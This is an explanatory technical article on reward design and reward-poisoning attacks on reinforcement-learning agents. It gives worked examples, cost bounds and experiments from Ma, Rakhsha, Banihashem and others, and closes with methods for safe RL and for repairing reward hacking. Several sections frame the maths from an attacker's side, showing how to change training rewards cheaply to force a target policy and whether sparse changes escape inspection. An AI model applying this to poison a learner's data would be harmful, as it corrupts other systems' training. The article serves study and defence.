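$$V(A) \ \ge\ R(A,\text{stay}) + \gamma V(A) + 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad (1-\gamma)V(A) \ \ge\ R(A,\text{stay}) + 1.$$

The condition for B is the same with B in place of A, and adding the two gives

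$$(1-\gamma)\big(V(A)+V(B)\big) \ \ge\ R(A,\text{stay}) + R(B,\text{stay}) + 2.$$

An agent that always moves alternates between the states, so $V(A) = R(A,\text{move})+\gamma V(B)$ and $V(B) = R(B,\text{move})+\gamma V(A)$. Adding these equations shows that the left-hand side equals $R(A,\text{move})+R(B,\text{move})$. The two rewards for moving must therefore total at least 2 more than the two rewards for staying. They initially total 2 less, so the designer must make up a difference of 4 by raising the rewards for moving, lowering those for staying, or both.

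There are many ways to divide up this total of 4, and each of the following satisfies the conditions in both states.

| Change | Sum of changes ($\ell_1$) | Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$) | Largest change ($\ell_\infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise both rewards for moving by 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Lower both rewards for staying by 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Raise moving by 1 and lower staying by 1 in both states | 4 | 2 | 1 |
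| Raise moving in A by 3.8 and lower staying in B by 0.2 | 4 | 3.81 | 3.8 |

The smallest possible values in the three columns are 4, 2 and 1. The changes have to add up to 4, and since there are only four rewards, at least one has to change by 1 or more. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a total change of 4, it is smallest when each reward changes by 1, which gives a norm of 2. The smallest change in the Euclidean norm is therefore the one that Ma and colleagues obtained from their solver, with rewards of 1 for moving and 0 for staying.

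The first three rows differ only in the choice of $V$. If both states have the value $v$, the formula gives a reward of $0.1v$ for moving and $0.1v-1$ for staying. Setting $v$ to 20, 0 and 10 produces the three rows in order.

In this example, all four changes are equally good for a designer who minimizes the sum. In larger problems, minimizing the sum usually concentrates the changes on a few rewards, because a linear program has a best solution at a corner of the feasible region, where many of the changes are exactly zero. The Euclidean norm penalizes one large change more than several small ones with the same total, so it spreads the changes out, though it still puts more where they have more effect. Minimizing the largest change spreads them further. Once one reward has changed by some amount, every other reward can change by as much without increasing the maximum, so the designer tends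 to alter a great many of them.

The choice of measure should depend on what makes a change costly. If each edit takes effort or risks discovery, as when someone has to break into a database to alter a record, the sum is a reasonable approximation. If people would overlook small errors but notice a large one, the largest change is a better measure. None of the three measures distinguishes raising a reward from lowering it, which matters a great deal to a designer who has to pay for the rewards.

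### Bounds from the shortfall in Q-values

Ma and colleagues also give upper and lower bounds on the cost that the designer can calculate without solving the program. The bounds depend on how far the target action falls short under the original rewards, in the state where it does worst:

$$\Delta = \max_{s}\Big[\max_{a\neq\pi^{\dagger}(s)}\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) + \varepsilon\Big]_{+}.$$

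$\bar Q$ contains the optimal Q-values under the original rewards, and the subscript + means that a negative number counts as zero. If $\Delta$ is zero, the agent already follows the target policy by the required margin. Suppose that the learner's record has $T$ entries and that the rarest combination of state and action appears $n_{\min}$ times. For the $\ell_p$ norm, the least cost then satisfies

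$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\; n_{\min}^{1/p} \ \le\ \text{least cost} \ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\; T^{1/p}.$$

In the two-state example, $\bar Q$ is 10 for staying and 9 for moving, so $\Delta = 10-9+1 = 2$. Each of the four combinations appears once.

| Measure of cost | Lower bound | Least cost | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.1 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.1 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Largest change | 0.1 | 1 | 1.9 |

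The proof of the upper bound constructs a change that works by raising the Q-value of every target action by $\Delta/2$, lowering all the others by $\Delta/2$, and computing the rewards that would produce these Q-values. A reward is a Q-value minus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. The Q-value changes by $\Delta/2$ and the value of the next state by at most $\Delta/2$, so no reward changes by more than $(1+\gamma)\Delta/2$. In the two-state example, this construction happens to give the smallest change that works. The Q-value of moving goes from 9 to 10 and that of staying from 10 to 9. The best Q-value in each state is still 10, so each reward changes by only 1. The bound of 1.9 allows for cases where the value of the next state also changes and makes the required reward change larger.

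The lower bound comes from the state where the target action does worst. To close a gap of $\Delta$ there, either the target action's Q-value must rise by at least $\Delta/2$ or the rival action's must fall by at least $\Delta/2$. If each reward changes by at most $x$, no Q-value can change by more than $x + \gamma x + \gamma^2 x + \dots = x/(1-\gamma)$. At least one reward must therefore change by at least $(1-\gamma)\Delta/2$.

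As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the lower bound falls towards zero while the upper bound hardly changes. For the largest change, the upper bound is $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times the lower bound, which is 19 times for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 199 times for $\gamma = 0.99$. For the other norms, the gap also grows with the number of entries in the record. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 124 entries, one for each combination, the upper bound on the Euclidean norm is about 212 times the lower bound.

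The lower bound is exact in some problems, even though the true cost in the two-state example does not depend on $\gamma$. Suppose an agent chooses once between two rooms and then stays in the chosen room forever. The first room gives a reward of 1 at every step and the second gives 0. The choice itself gives no reward, and $\gamma = 0.9$, so choosing the first room is worth 9 and choosing the second is worth 0. If the designer wants the agent to choose the second room by a margin of 1, then $\Delta = 10$, and the lower bound on the largest change is 0.5.

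A change of 0.5 to each reward is enough. The designer adds 0.5 to the rewards for choosing the empty room and for each step spent there, and subtracts 0.5 from the rewards for choosing the paying room and for each step spent there. The empty room is then worth $0.5 + 0.9\times 5 = 5$ and the paying room is worth $-0.5 + 0.9\times 5 = 4$.

The original shortfall is 9 in the room problem and 1 in the two-state example, but the largest change needed in the room problem is only half as big. In the room problem, a single decision determines what the agent receives at every later step, so a small change to each step's reward adds up. In the two-state example, staying once instead of moving gains the agent 1, after which it goes back and forth as before, so small changes do not add up in the target's favour. Bounds that depend only on $\Delta$ and $\gamma$ must hold for both problems, so they are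 far apart when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

Ma and colleagues suggest that, before solving the program, attackers can use $\Delta$ to estimate how large the reward change must be. The bounds are wide, so they are more useful for showing how the required change grows. It grows in proportion to $\Delta$. As the size of the record, $T$, increases, it grows at most in proportion to $T$ when measured by the sum and to $\sqrt{T}$ when measured by the Euclidean norm. The bound on the largest single change does not depend on $T$.

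### Rare records and rarely visited states

Ma and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal attack that shifts every record of the same state and action by the same amount. If the two-state data contained 100 copies of each record, the attacker could change all 400 rewards by 1. This would raise the Euclidean norm of the changes from 2 to 20 and the sum of their absolute values from 4 to 400, but the largest change would still be 1. If only the sum matters, the attacker could just as well alter one copy by 100 instead of 100 copies by 1, although the Euclidean norm would then be ten times as large.

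When a combination of state and action appears rarely in the data, an attacker can shift its average reward with a smaller total change, because each altered entry has more influence on the average. Suppose the data came from an agent that nearly always stayed, with 99 records of staying and one of moving in each of two states. The smallest successful attack, measured by the Euclidean norm, raises each of the two rewards for moving by 1.98 and lowers each of the 198 rewards for staying by 0.02. The norm of this change is 2.81, compared with 14.1 for changing all 200 rewards by 1. Data from an agent following its original policy will often contain few examples of the target actions, which makes the learner easier to attack.

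States that the agent rarely visits can have the opposite effect and make the necessary reward change larger. This happens when the designer requires a margin in the overall score instead of in the Q-values, as Rakhsha and colleagues do. Written out directly, a score margin requires one constraint for each rival policy. There are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, so with two actions and 100 states the target has about $10^{30}$ rivals.

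Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. There are only $|S|(|A|-1)$ of these, or 100 in this case. Their proof uses a formula for the difference between the score of the target policy and that of the neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\rho^{\text{target}} - \rho^{\text{neighbour}} = \mu^{\text{neighbour}}(s)\,\big[Q(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) - Q(s,a)\big].$$

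The Q-values are those of the target policy, and $\mu^{\text{neighbour}}(s)$ is the occupancy of $s$ under the neighbour. The loss from deviating in one state is the loss per deviation multiplied by how often the agent deviates there.

Suppose the target policy scores at least $\varepsilon$ higher than each of its neighbours. The formula then implies that the target action has the highest Q-value in every state, so the target is the only optimal policy. The rest of the proof resembles the argument behind Abel and colleagues' fringe. We can turn any other policy into the target by switching to the target action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the score. The last policy before the target is a neighbour, so the target scores at least $\varepsilon$ higher than it, and therefore at least $\varepsilon$ higher than the policy we started from.

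If the transitions are fixed, each comparison with a neighbouring policy is a linear constraint on the rewards, so the optimization problem is again convex.

The price of a score margin follows from the same formula. To beat a neighbour by $\varepsilon$ in score, the target action has to beat action $a$ in Q-value by $\varepsilon/\mu^{\text{neighbour}}(s)$. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore measure the required shift by

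$$\chi_{\varepsilon}(s,a) = \left[\frac{\rho^{\text{neighbour}} - \rho^{\text{target}} + \varepsilon}{\mu^{\text{neighbour}}(s)}\right]_{+},$$

with all quantities computed under the original rewards. If the deviating agent spends 1% of its time in a state, a score margin of 0.1 requires a Q-value margin of 10 there. When the two actions also lead to the same next states, the designer can only achieve this by separating their immediate rewards by 10.

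In the two-state example, the agent starts in A. If it deviates by staying in A, its occupancy of A is 1. If it deviates by staying in B, its occupancy of B is 0.9, since it spends its first step in A. A score margin of 1 requires shifts of 2 in A and 2.11 in B, whereas a Q-value margin of 1 would require 2 in both. The difference is small here because the agent reaches B after one step.

The designer needs a score margin if the agent accepts any policy whose overall score is close enough to the best, since even a large mistake in a rare state may lower that score too little for the agent to reject the policy. A margin in Q-values is better if the agent compares actions one decision at a time and might misjudge their values slightly. It protects every state equally and requires smaller reward changes in rare states than a score margin does.

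Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, for agents that maximize average reward, the smallest sufficient reward change has a norm between $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\chi_{\varepsilon}\rVert_{\infty}$ and $\lVert\chi_{\varepsilon}\rVert_{p}$. The upper bound comes from an off-target modification that lowers the reward of each non-target action by $\chi_{\varepsilon}(s,a)$. This is the smallest sufficient off-target modification in every norm, and it can be computed without a solver.

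In the lower bound, $\alpha$ plays a role similar to $1-\gamma$ in Ma and colleagues' bound. Without discounting, a difference between two actions stops mattering only when their consequences become the same, and $\alpha$ is the minimum overlap between the next-state distributions of any two actions, taken in any two states. On Rakhsha and colleagues' four-state chain, where every action has a 10% chance of sending the agent to a random state, $\alpha$ is 0.1. For the largest change, the upper bound is then 20 times the lower bound. In a deterministic environment where two actions lead to different states, $\alpha$ is zero and the lower bound is useless.

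Leaving the target actions' rewards unchanged can require larger changes to the other rewards. In the two-state example with a Q-value margin of 1, the smallest off-target modification lowers both rewards for staying by 2, whereas no reward has to change by more than 1 if all of them can be modified. Off-target modifications have an advantage against an agent that is still learning, because the attacker no longer has to change any rewards once the agent follows the target policy.

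### Grid worlds and a vehicle

Ma and colleagues ran their program on two grid worlds and the simulated vehicle. The data for each grid had one record for every state-action pair. In the first grid, the agent earns −1 for stepping onto a white cell, −10 for stepping onto a grey cell, and 2 for reaching the goal, where it then stays and earns 0 forever. Its original policy takes a longer route to avoid the grey cells, and the attacker wants it to take a shorter one that crosses two of them. The second grid has two goals, worth 1 and 2, and every other step earns −1. The agent originally goes to the goal worth 1 because it is closer, and the attacker wants it to go to the goal worth 2. Both grid attacks used a margin of 0.1 in Q-values.

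The attack on the vehicle, described above, changes one component of the controller's offset from almost exactly zero to 1.35.

All three attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues computed each one twice, once minimizing the Euclidean norm and once minimizing the sum.

| Task | Euclidean norm of changes | Euclidean norm of original rewards | Sum of changes | Sum of original rewards (absolute values) | Rewards altered when minimizing the sum |
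|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with grey cells | 2.64 | 21.61 | 3.27 | 105 | 1 |
| Grid with two goals | 0.38 | 11.09 | 1.05 | 121 | 12 of 124 |
| Vehicle | 0.73 | 112.94 | 5.44 | 2,088.57 | 10 of 400 |

With the Euclidean norm, the attack on the first grid raised rewards along the target route and lowered them along the original one. The changes were larger near the start, where discounting reduces their effect less. But the largest change, an increase of 2.139, was at the goal and accounted for about two thirds of the squared norm.

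This happened because the target policy has to name an action in every state, including the goal, where Ma and colleagues chose "go up". All four actions at the goal originally earned 0, so the attacker had to raise the reward for going up to give it a margin over the other three. Raising it further also changed the route, with only a small total change to the rewards. The agent can keep going up at the goal and collect the reward each time, so it earns more by arriving as early as possible, even through the grey cells.

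When the attacker minimized the sum instead, the only change left was an increase of 3.27 in the reward for going up at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 3.27 at every step is worth 32.7, and each step of delay in reaching the goal loses a tenth of that. The value kept by arriving sooner compensates for the penalties on the short route.

### Is a small norm a small change?

Ma and colleagues call these changes small compared with the original rewards. Measured by the Euclidean norm, the changes are 12% of the original rewards in the first grid, 3% in the second and 0.6% for the vehicle. These ratios are a poor measure of how large the changes are.

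Adding a large enough constant to every reward makes the ratio of the change's norm to the rewards' norm as small as desired, without affecting the agent's behavior. In the two-state example, the cheapest change has a norm of 2 and the original rewards have a norm of 1.41, so the change is larger than the rewards. If 100 is added to every original reward, the cheapest change still has a norm of 2, but the rewards now have a norm of 201 and the ratio is 1%.

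A few large rewards can also distort the ratio. The two published norms for the first grid, 21.61 and 105, fit only one combination of the rewards in that task: four of −10, one of 2, 63 of −1, and the rest zero. The four entries of −10 make up 86% of the squared norm. Without them, the norm of the original rewards would be 8.2, and the same change would be 32% of that norm instead of 12%.

In the first grid, however, the largest Euclidean change to a single reward, 2.139, is bigger than the reward of 2 for reaching the goal, which was the original task. Anyone who looked through the data would also notice a reward of 2.139 or 3.27, because the original rewards take only four values (−10, −1, 0 and 2). In the second grid, the 12 altered rewards changed by less than 0.09 on average, but a reward of −0.91 would still stand out among dozens of −1s.

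The vehicle example better supports the claim that the change can be small. Its rewards vary continuously and have an average size of about 5.2, while a Euclidean norm of 0.73 over 400 records means a typical change of about 0.04. A person reading the altered rewards would probably see nothing wrong, but a computer might detect the attack, at least when it alters only ten rewards by an average of 0.54. The original rewards in this simulation are an exact quadratic function of the vehicle's state and control, so the altered ones could stand out from the function that fits the rest. Ma and colleagues expect sparse attacks to be harder to detect, but that depends on whether an inspector checks a sample of the records or tests all of them against a model.

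The norm is most useful for comparing different ways of inducing the same policy in the same environment, and the convex program uses it only for that. It does not measure how much the agent's behaviour changes, since a shaping reward of any size does not change it. It also does not measure how much extra reward the agent will collect. In the first grid, the norm counts the single change at the goal once, as 3.27, but an agent that stays there receives it at every step.

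## Why is the problem harder when several policies would be acceptable?

A planner who wants walkers off the grass may not care which other route they take. Accepting more policies can lower the minimum cost and never raises it, since the planner can still target any one of them, but it makes the minimum much harder to find. Banihashem and colleagues call this version of the problem admissible policy teaching. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a cost even roughly close to the minimum, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution.

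The designer begins with a list of permitted actions for each state. A policy is admissible if it takes only permitted actions in the states it visits. As before, the agent may adopt any policy whose score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, so every such policy must be admissible. Not every admissible policy has to score that well, so the impossibility results of Abel and colleagues don't apply.

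The designer also wants the agent to do well by the original rewards, which still describe the task. The full problem is

$$\min_{R}\ \max_{\pi}\ \lVert R-\bar R\rVert_2-\lambda\,\rho^{\pi,\bar R}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{OPT}^{\varepsilon}(R)\subseteq\Pi^{\mathrm{adm}},\quad \pi\in\mathrm{OPT}^{\varepsilon}(R).$$

$\mathrm{OPT}^{\varepsilon}(R)$ is the set of near-optimal policies, $\Pi^{\mathrm{adm}}$ is the set of admissible ones, and $\lambda\ge 0$ is the weight of performance relative to the cost of changing rewards. The designer takes the maximum over $\pi$ as a precaution, assuming that the agent will pick the near-optimal policy that performs worst under the original rewards.

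The designer can sometimes break ties instead of assuming the agent will choose the worst tied policy. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, a 2024 paper, considers a designer who has a budget for bonuses and wants the agent to spend time in certain states. If several policies tie for the agent and some budget is left, the designer can add the same small bonus to each of those states. Among the tied policies, the agent then prefers the one that spends the most time in those states. The bonus has to be small enough that no policy outside the tie becomes the agent's best choice.

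### Too many policies to try

With a single target policy, the designer's problem is convex, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. When several policies are acceptable, the average may not be a solution. Suppose there is one state, with a forbidden action that has reward 1 and two permitted actions that have reward 0, and the reward of some permitted action must exceed that of the forbidden action by 1. The designer can lower the forbidden action's reward to 0 and raise either permitted action's reward to 1, at a cost of $\sqrt2$. Averaging these two solutions gives the forbidden action a reward of 0 and both permitted actions a reward of 0.5, so the margin is only half of what is required.

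Here the designer could solve the problem once for each permitted action and keep the solution that changes the rewards less. But with 100 states and two permitted actions in each, there can be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, admissible policies to try. For a single target policy, it is enough to check its neighbours, but no similar shortcut is known for choosing the target.

The hardness theorem of Banihashem and colleagues covers even the simpler case $\lambda=0$, where only the cost matters. For any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems whose least cost is at most some number $\xi$ from problems whose least cost is more than

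$$\xi\,\sqrt{(|S|\,|A|)^{1-p}}.$$

An efficient method that always came within this factor of the least cost could distinguish the two kinds of problem. With 10,000 combinations of state and action, the factor approaches 100 as $p$ approaches 0. The theorem holds for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$ and any fixed discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. It concerns the worst case, so a particular park may be easy.

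The proof translates a known hard puzzle, exact cover by 3-sets, into a reward design problem. The puzzle gives $3k$ elements and a list of groups of three, and asks whether some $k$ of the groups together contain every element exactly once. With elements 1 to 6 and the groups {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}, the answer is yes, because the first and last groups cover every element without overlapping.

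In the reward design problem, each element and each group has its own state. In an element's state, the agent can take a forbidden action or a permitted action that leads to a group containing that element. The permitted actions aren't better than the forbidden one by the required margin. Raising the reward in a group's state by 1 fixes this for all three of its elements, so the designer wants to raise the rewards of groups that together contain every element.

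Another state limits how many groups the designer can use. Its forbidden action leads to a random group, so every raise makes that action more attractive, and the permitted action keeps its margin only if the raises add up to at most about $k$. In the example, the designer raises two rewards by 1, for a cost of $\sqrt2$. If the last group were {2,5,6}, covering elements 1, 4 and 6 would take all three groups, and the raises would exceed the limit. The designer would then have to change other rewards, in every one of the very many copies the construction includes of the states where they occur. The least cost is therefore low if the puzzle has a solution and very high if it doesn't.

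### Choosing one policy and forcing it

Banihashem and colleagues replace the original problem with a surrogate, in which the designer picks one admissible policy and changes the rewards so that it scores at least $\varepsilon$ higher than any policy that acts differently in a state the chosen policy visits. The surrogate is just as hard to solve in the worst case, but it lets the designer search over policies and use the methods for a single target to compute how much the rewards must change for each one.

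The surrogate's cost can be higher than the least cost because it separates policies that the designer would allow to tie. Suppose there is one state with two permitted actions that each have reward 5 and a forbidden action that has reward 1, and the margin is 1. The original rewards already satisfy the designer, so the least cost is zero. The surrogate has to separate the two permitted actions, and the smallest change that does this raises one reward to 5.5 and lowers the other to 4.5, at a cost of 0.71.

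Solving the surrogate exactly gives a reward function whose value in the original problem is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\,|A|}$$

above the minimum, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero occupancy that any deterministic policy gives to any state. To prove this, Banihashem and colleagues start from the best solution to the original problem and the agent's best policy under it. They lower the reward of every other action by $\varepsilon/\mu_{\min}$ in the states that this policy visits. Any policy that departs from it in one of those states then loses at least $\mu_{\min}\times\varepsilon/\mu_{\min}=\varepsilon$ in score. The bound is the most that these reductions can add to the cost.

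The guarantee can be weak. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state that the agent enters once, after ten steps, has an occupancy of $0.1\times0.9^{10}\approx0.035$. If this is the smallest occupancy, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 100 state-action pairs, the bound on the error is about 29. The actual error may be far smaller, since the proof lowers rewards even where this is unnecessary.

### When actions do not affect the next state

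The problem becomes easy if the agent's actions don't affect which state it reaches next. The agent then takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the designer can treat each state separately.

Let $a^*$ be the action that the designer wants in state $s$. To win by $\varepsilon$ in score, $a^*$ has to pay at least $\varepsilon/\mu(s)$ more than every other action, where $\mu(s)$ is the occupancy of the state. The cheapest way to arrange this is to choose a threshold $x$, cut every other reward above $x$ down to $x$, and set the reward for $a^*$ to $x+\varepsilon/\mu(s)$. The squared cost is

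$$\Big(x+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s)}-\bar R(s,a^*)\Big)^2+\sum_{a\neq a^*}\big[\bar R(s,a)-x\big]_+^2,$$

and setting its derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{a\neq a^*}\big[\bar R(s,a)-x\big]_+ \;=\; x+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s)}-\bar R(s,a^*).$$

The left side is the total of all the cuts and the right side is the raise for $a^*$, so the two must be equal.

In an example with a single state, two forbidden actions have rewards of 5 and 4, the permitted action has a reward of 1, and $\varepsilon=1$. The agent is always in this state, so $\mu(s)=1$. The equation is $(5-x)+(4-x)=x$, which gives $x=3$, so the forbidden actions end up with rewards of 3 each and the permitted action with 4. The changes are −2, −1 and +3, and the cost is $\sqrt{4+1+9}=\sqrt{14}\approx3.74$. Raising only the permitted action's reward, to 6, would cost 5. Lowering only the forbidden actions' rewards,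 to 0, would cost $\sqrt{41}\approx6.40$.

If there are several permitted actions, the designer should choose the one with the highest original reward. Banihashem and colleagues prove this with an exchange argument. Suppose permitted action A has a higher original reward than permitted action B, but the new rewards make B the best action. Swapping the new rewards of A and B makes A the best and never increases the cost. In the example, if a second permitted action had an original reward of 0, inducing it would have a cost of 4.55, compared with 3.74 for the first.

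When actions don't affect the next state, the admissible policy that takes the smallest change in rewards to induce is also the best one by the original rewards, whatever the value of $\lambda$. When actions affect the next state, these can be two different policies. A policy that earns a lot by the original rewards may pass through many states where forbidden actions are tempting, and so need a larger change in rewards than a lower-earning policy that passes through few.

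### Bounds on cost and lost performance

For general environments, Banihashem and colleagues bound the best value of the surrogate by comparing it with the agent's original optimal policy $\pi^*$. Let $\Phi$ be the cost of the reward change plus $\lambda$ times the loss in original score. They give one pair of bounds based on scores and another based on Q-values:

$$\Big(\lambda+\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\Big)\Delta_\rho\ \le\ \Phi\ \le\ \Big(\lambda+\tfrac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\Big)\Delta_\rho+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S||A|},$$

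$$\Big(\lambda\mu_{\min}+\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\Big)\Delta_Q\ \le\ \Phi\ \le\ \Big(\lambda+\sqrt{|S|}\Big)\Delta_Q+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S||A|}.$$

The performance gap $\Delta_\rho$ is the difference in original score between $\pi^*$ and the best admissible policy. The Q-gap $\Delta_Q$ is based on single decisions. In each state an admissible policy visits, its action may have a lower original Q-value than the optimal action. The policy's worst shortfall is the largest such difference, and $\Delta_Q$ is the smallest worst shortfall among all admissible policies.

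Both upper bounds come from the same reward change. In each state that the chosen policy visits, the change raises the reward for the policy's action by the amount its Q-value falls short of the optimal action's. The two Q-values are then equal, so every state keeps the value it had under $\pi^*$. Lowering the rewards for the other actions in those states creates the margin, which accounts for the last term of each bound.

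The two upper bounds come from limiting either the total of the raises or the largest raise. The shortfalls, weighted by occupancy, add up to the difference in score, so the raises for the best admissible policy total at most $\Delta_\rho/\mu_{\min}$. If the designer instead chooses the policy that achieves $\Delta_Q$, no raise is larger than $\Delta_Q$. There are at most $|S|$ raises, so their Euclidean norm is at most $\sqrt{|S|}\,\Delta_Q$. The lower bounds use Ma and colleagues' argument that a small change in rewards can close only a small gap in Q-values.

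With 25 states, $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda=1$ and a smallest occupancy of 0.035, the lower and upper score bounds multiply $\Delta_\rho$ by 1.05 and about 30, while the lower and upper Q-value bounds multiply $\Delta_Q$ by 0.085 and 6. $\Delta_Q$ is never smaller than $\Delta_\rho$, and can be much larger if the worst decision comes in a state the agent rarely visits. In this example, the Q-value upper bound is smaller than the score upper bound as long as $\Delta_Q$ is less than about five times $\Delta_\rho$. The margin term can be larger than everything else in either bound.

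Unlike the least cost itself, $\Delta_Q$ is easy to compute, using an algorithm called Q-greedy. In each state, the algorithm picks the permitted action with the smallest shortfall, then it finds the state where this shortfall is largest. A policy can have a smaller worst shortfall only if it avoids that state, so the algorithm removes the state, along with every action that might lead there and any state that has no actions left. It repeats this until it has to remove a possible starting state, then returns the policy from the round with the smallest worst shortfall.

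### A local search

Q-greedy ignores everything except the worst decision, while the best admissible policy ignores the cost of inducing it. Banihashem and colleagues combine the two concerns in a local search called Constrain-and-Optimize:

1. Start with the best admissible policy by the original rewards, and compute the cost of forcing it.
2. Go through the states that this policy visits, beginning with those where its action has the largest shortfall in Q-value, because those actions are likely to be the most expensive to induce.
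3. In the state under consideration, ban the policy's current action as well. Find the best policy that remains, and compute the cost of forcing that one.
4. If the new policy has a lower cost minus $\lambda$ times its original score, adopt it, keep the ban and return to step 2. Otherwise lift the ban and try the next state.
5. Stop when no state gives an improvement.

Each accepted ban shrinks the set of available policies, so the search must end. It never does worse than its starting point, but it may miss the best solution because it tries only one new ban at a time and never lifts an accepted ban, even if later changes would make the banned action worthwhile.

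To estimate a policy's cost, the search needs a version of the single-target program that allows for states the policy never visits. In visited states, the program requires the Q-value of the policy's action to exceed that of every other action by a margin that grows as the occupancy shrinks. In unvisited states, it doesn't specify an action and only requires the assumed value of the state to be at least the Q-value of every action there. If the true value is lower, departing from the policy is even less attractive, so the solution still works. The solution's cost exceeds the true least cost by at most the Euclidean norm of all the margins.

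### Cliff, hacked action and grass

Banihashem and colleagues tested the search in three small simulated environments, with $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. In each one, reaching a goal sends the agent back to the start.

In the cliff environment, the action at the goal gives a reward of 20 and every other action gives −1. The designer forbids any step onto the edge of the cliff. In the action-hacking environment, three goals give rewards of 50, 10 and 5, and other actions give −1. An action next to the start has a 0.2 probability of sending the agent up instead of right. The designer forbids the action leading to the goal with the reward of 50, suspecting that someone could tamper with it. The third environment, the park with grass, has 24 accessible squares, including four of grass and one of mud with a reward of −2.

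The table gives the cost of the reward change minus the original score of the policy it induces, so lower is better. The first column of results is for the agent's original optimal policy, which is not admissible in any of the three environments. Forcing even this policy has a cost, because it has to outscore the other policies by the margin.

| Environment | Original optimal policy (not admissible) | Best admissible policy | Q-greedy policy | Constrain-and-Optimize |
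|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.27 | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action hacking | −2.04 | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | −9.54 | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the cliff environment, the search kept the best admissible policy, which takes a longer route to the goal. The Q-greedy policy moves back and forth between the start and the square below it and never reaches the goal. It earns −1 at every step, so its score is −1. That score contributes 1 to its total of 3.93, and the reward change contributes the other 2.93.

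In the action-hacking environment, the search found rewards that led the agent to the goal worth 5, because leading it to the goal worth 10 would have required a larger change to the rewards. In the park, the best admissible policy walks around the grass to the goal that the agent originally preferred. The search instead found rewards that led the agent to the other goal, which gave up some of the original reward but required a smaller change.

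These choices depend on $\lambda$, the number of units of reward change that one unit of score is worth. When Banihashem and colleagues increased $\lambda$, forcing the best admissible policy became more competitive, because no admissible policy has a higher original score. Increasing the margin worsened the result of this approach more than the result of the search.

The search starts from the best admissible policy, so it was sure to match or beat that policy. It beat Q-greedy in all three environments, which is better evidence that it balances cost and performance well. Banihashem and colleagues did not compute the true minimum, so the tests don't show how close the search came to it.

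### Unknown transitions and agents that learn

Constrain-and-Optimize needs exact transition probabilities and a complete table of states and actions. It also assumes that the agent receives the new rewards in advance and plans with them. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions but usually also changes the designer's objective.

Uncertainty about transitions can make it hard even to check a list of permitted actions. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) studies lists meant to keep the agent's performance near the optimum whichever permitted actions it takes. If the transition probabilities can vary independently within given ranges, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given list always meets this standard. The proof uses Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network in two so that as many links as possible run between the parts.

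A designer who forbids states instead of actions can make do with less information. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty on unsafe end states that makes an optimal agent minimize its chance of reaching them. Their formula sets the reward in those states just below

$$\min\Big\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\Big\}.$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards in the task, $D$ is the longest expected time to reach an end state, and $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, the goal is two steps away, an unsafe state is one step away, and nothing is random. Then $C=1$ and $D=2$, and the unsafe state's reward must be less than −2, or the agent will go there to save a step.

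The formula can set the unsafe state's reward much lower than necessary, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues present it as an exact threshold. If the reward for the final step to the goal were 10 in the same example, the formula would require a reward below −22 in the unsafe state. But the agent would earn 9 by going to the goal, so any unsafe reward below 9 would be enough. The excess matters in practice because large penalties slow learning.

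The method doesn't require known transitions. As the agent learns, it tracks its lowest and highest value estimates and uses the difference as the penalty whenever it enters an unsafe state. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot with continuous controls, which had to reach a goal without touching hazards. The robot learned the task while largely avoiding the hazards, whereas agents trained with earlier methods often hit them.

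*A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) presents a method that also adjusts rewards during training and can limit how often the agent uses each action. The penalty on an action grows while the agent's use of that action is above its upper limit, and shrinks when use falls below the limit. A neural network can store these penalties instead of a table. The method aims to satisfy the limits, not to minimize the distance from the original rewards.

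Penalties alone can teach an agent to do nothing, much as the Q-greedy policy stayed near the start in the cliff example. *RLVP* (2026) recommends penalizing specific actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command, while keeping the reward for completing the task. It also recommends rewarding the agent for doing what the rule requires, so that it has something to aim for. Once the agent reliably complies, the trainer can phase out these extra rewards and penalties. Phasing them out would fail with the planning agent of Banihashem and colleagues whenever the forbidden action originally earned more reward, because the agent would recompute its best policy and return to that action.

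All of these methods assume that the designer can say in advance what is forbidden. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead learns a correction to an imperfect, human-written reward function from people's preferences between examples of behaviour. The training favours corrections only where the original function gives a high reward to something that people's preferences count against.

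## What if the change is a payment and the agent's preferences are unknown?

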